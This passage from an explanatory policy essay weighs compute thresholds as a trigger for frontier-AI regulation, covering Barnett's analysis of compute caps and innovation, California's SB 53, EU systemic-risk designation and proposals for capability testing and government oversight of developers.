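The catalogue counts only the experiments in the published papers, not the failed attempts before them or the later work showing that an innovation still helped at scale, so a cap might have stopped more than half of the innovations. But researchers under a cap would have found ways to use less compute, so Barnett thinks his method overstates the effect. He also counts every innovation equally, whatever its gain.

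Barnett's most important omission for new abilities is post-training, including feedback training and reasoning training. He also excluded everything that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep to themselves. He suggests that post-training ideas may have needed less compute to develop than pre-training ones, in which case a cap would have been even less effective against them. This may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. The compute behind a typical pre-training innovation is already growing about 2.5× a year, and Barnett expects the median to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028 if that continues. A cap at that level might then slow progress.

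### Why keep a compute threshold?

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but nobody knows the model's abilities until it exists. California's law directs officials to prefer definitions that developers can apply in advance. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists criteria for revising the definition of a frontier model, and compute does well on two of them: whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

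A threshold also spares small companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the state's expert report, argues that thresholds help keep rules narrow and proportionate, though numerical ones may become obsolete and need updating. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest compute users are likely to encounter dangerous capabilities first, so monitoring them gives everyone else time to prepare. A company's compute also determines how many copies of a model it can run.

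These arguments support using compute to find the developers who deserve scrutiny first, but they give weaker support for using it to find every dangerous model. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about $10^{20}$ FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

Keeping the rule on the frontier means raising the threshold as training runs grow, while covering models with a given dangerous ability means lowering it as methods improve. California's law calls for yearly recommendations on keeping its definition at the frontier, the first due by 1 January 2027. Its preamble says that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed.

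### Tests of capability behind the compute line

California and New York already require large developers to set thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and to assess their models against them. A safety buffer would fit naturally into these rules. But the duties begin only after a model has crossed the compute line, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity would give companies a common standard, but it would miss most of the ability that post-training adds.

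EU law lets the European Commission designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above that threshold. The Commission may consider benchmark results in deciding. This would let regulators respond to a model like GPT-5 that achieves greater capability with less compute, if they know about it.

Davidson and colleagues want oversight to cover post-training and how companies deploy their models. *The Closing Window* recommends that companies report their models' abilities to governments, with options such as outside audits and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody can yet reliably translate a score into a level of risk.

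Capability tests also need someone who is required to run them. California's SB 53 does not require a developer to test a dangerous model built with a new method and $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A lower compute threshold that triggered only a short set of tests would cover some of these models, with some added burden on smaller companies, but it would still miss abilities that outsiders add after release.
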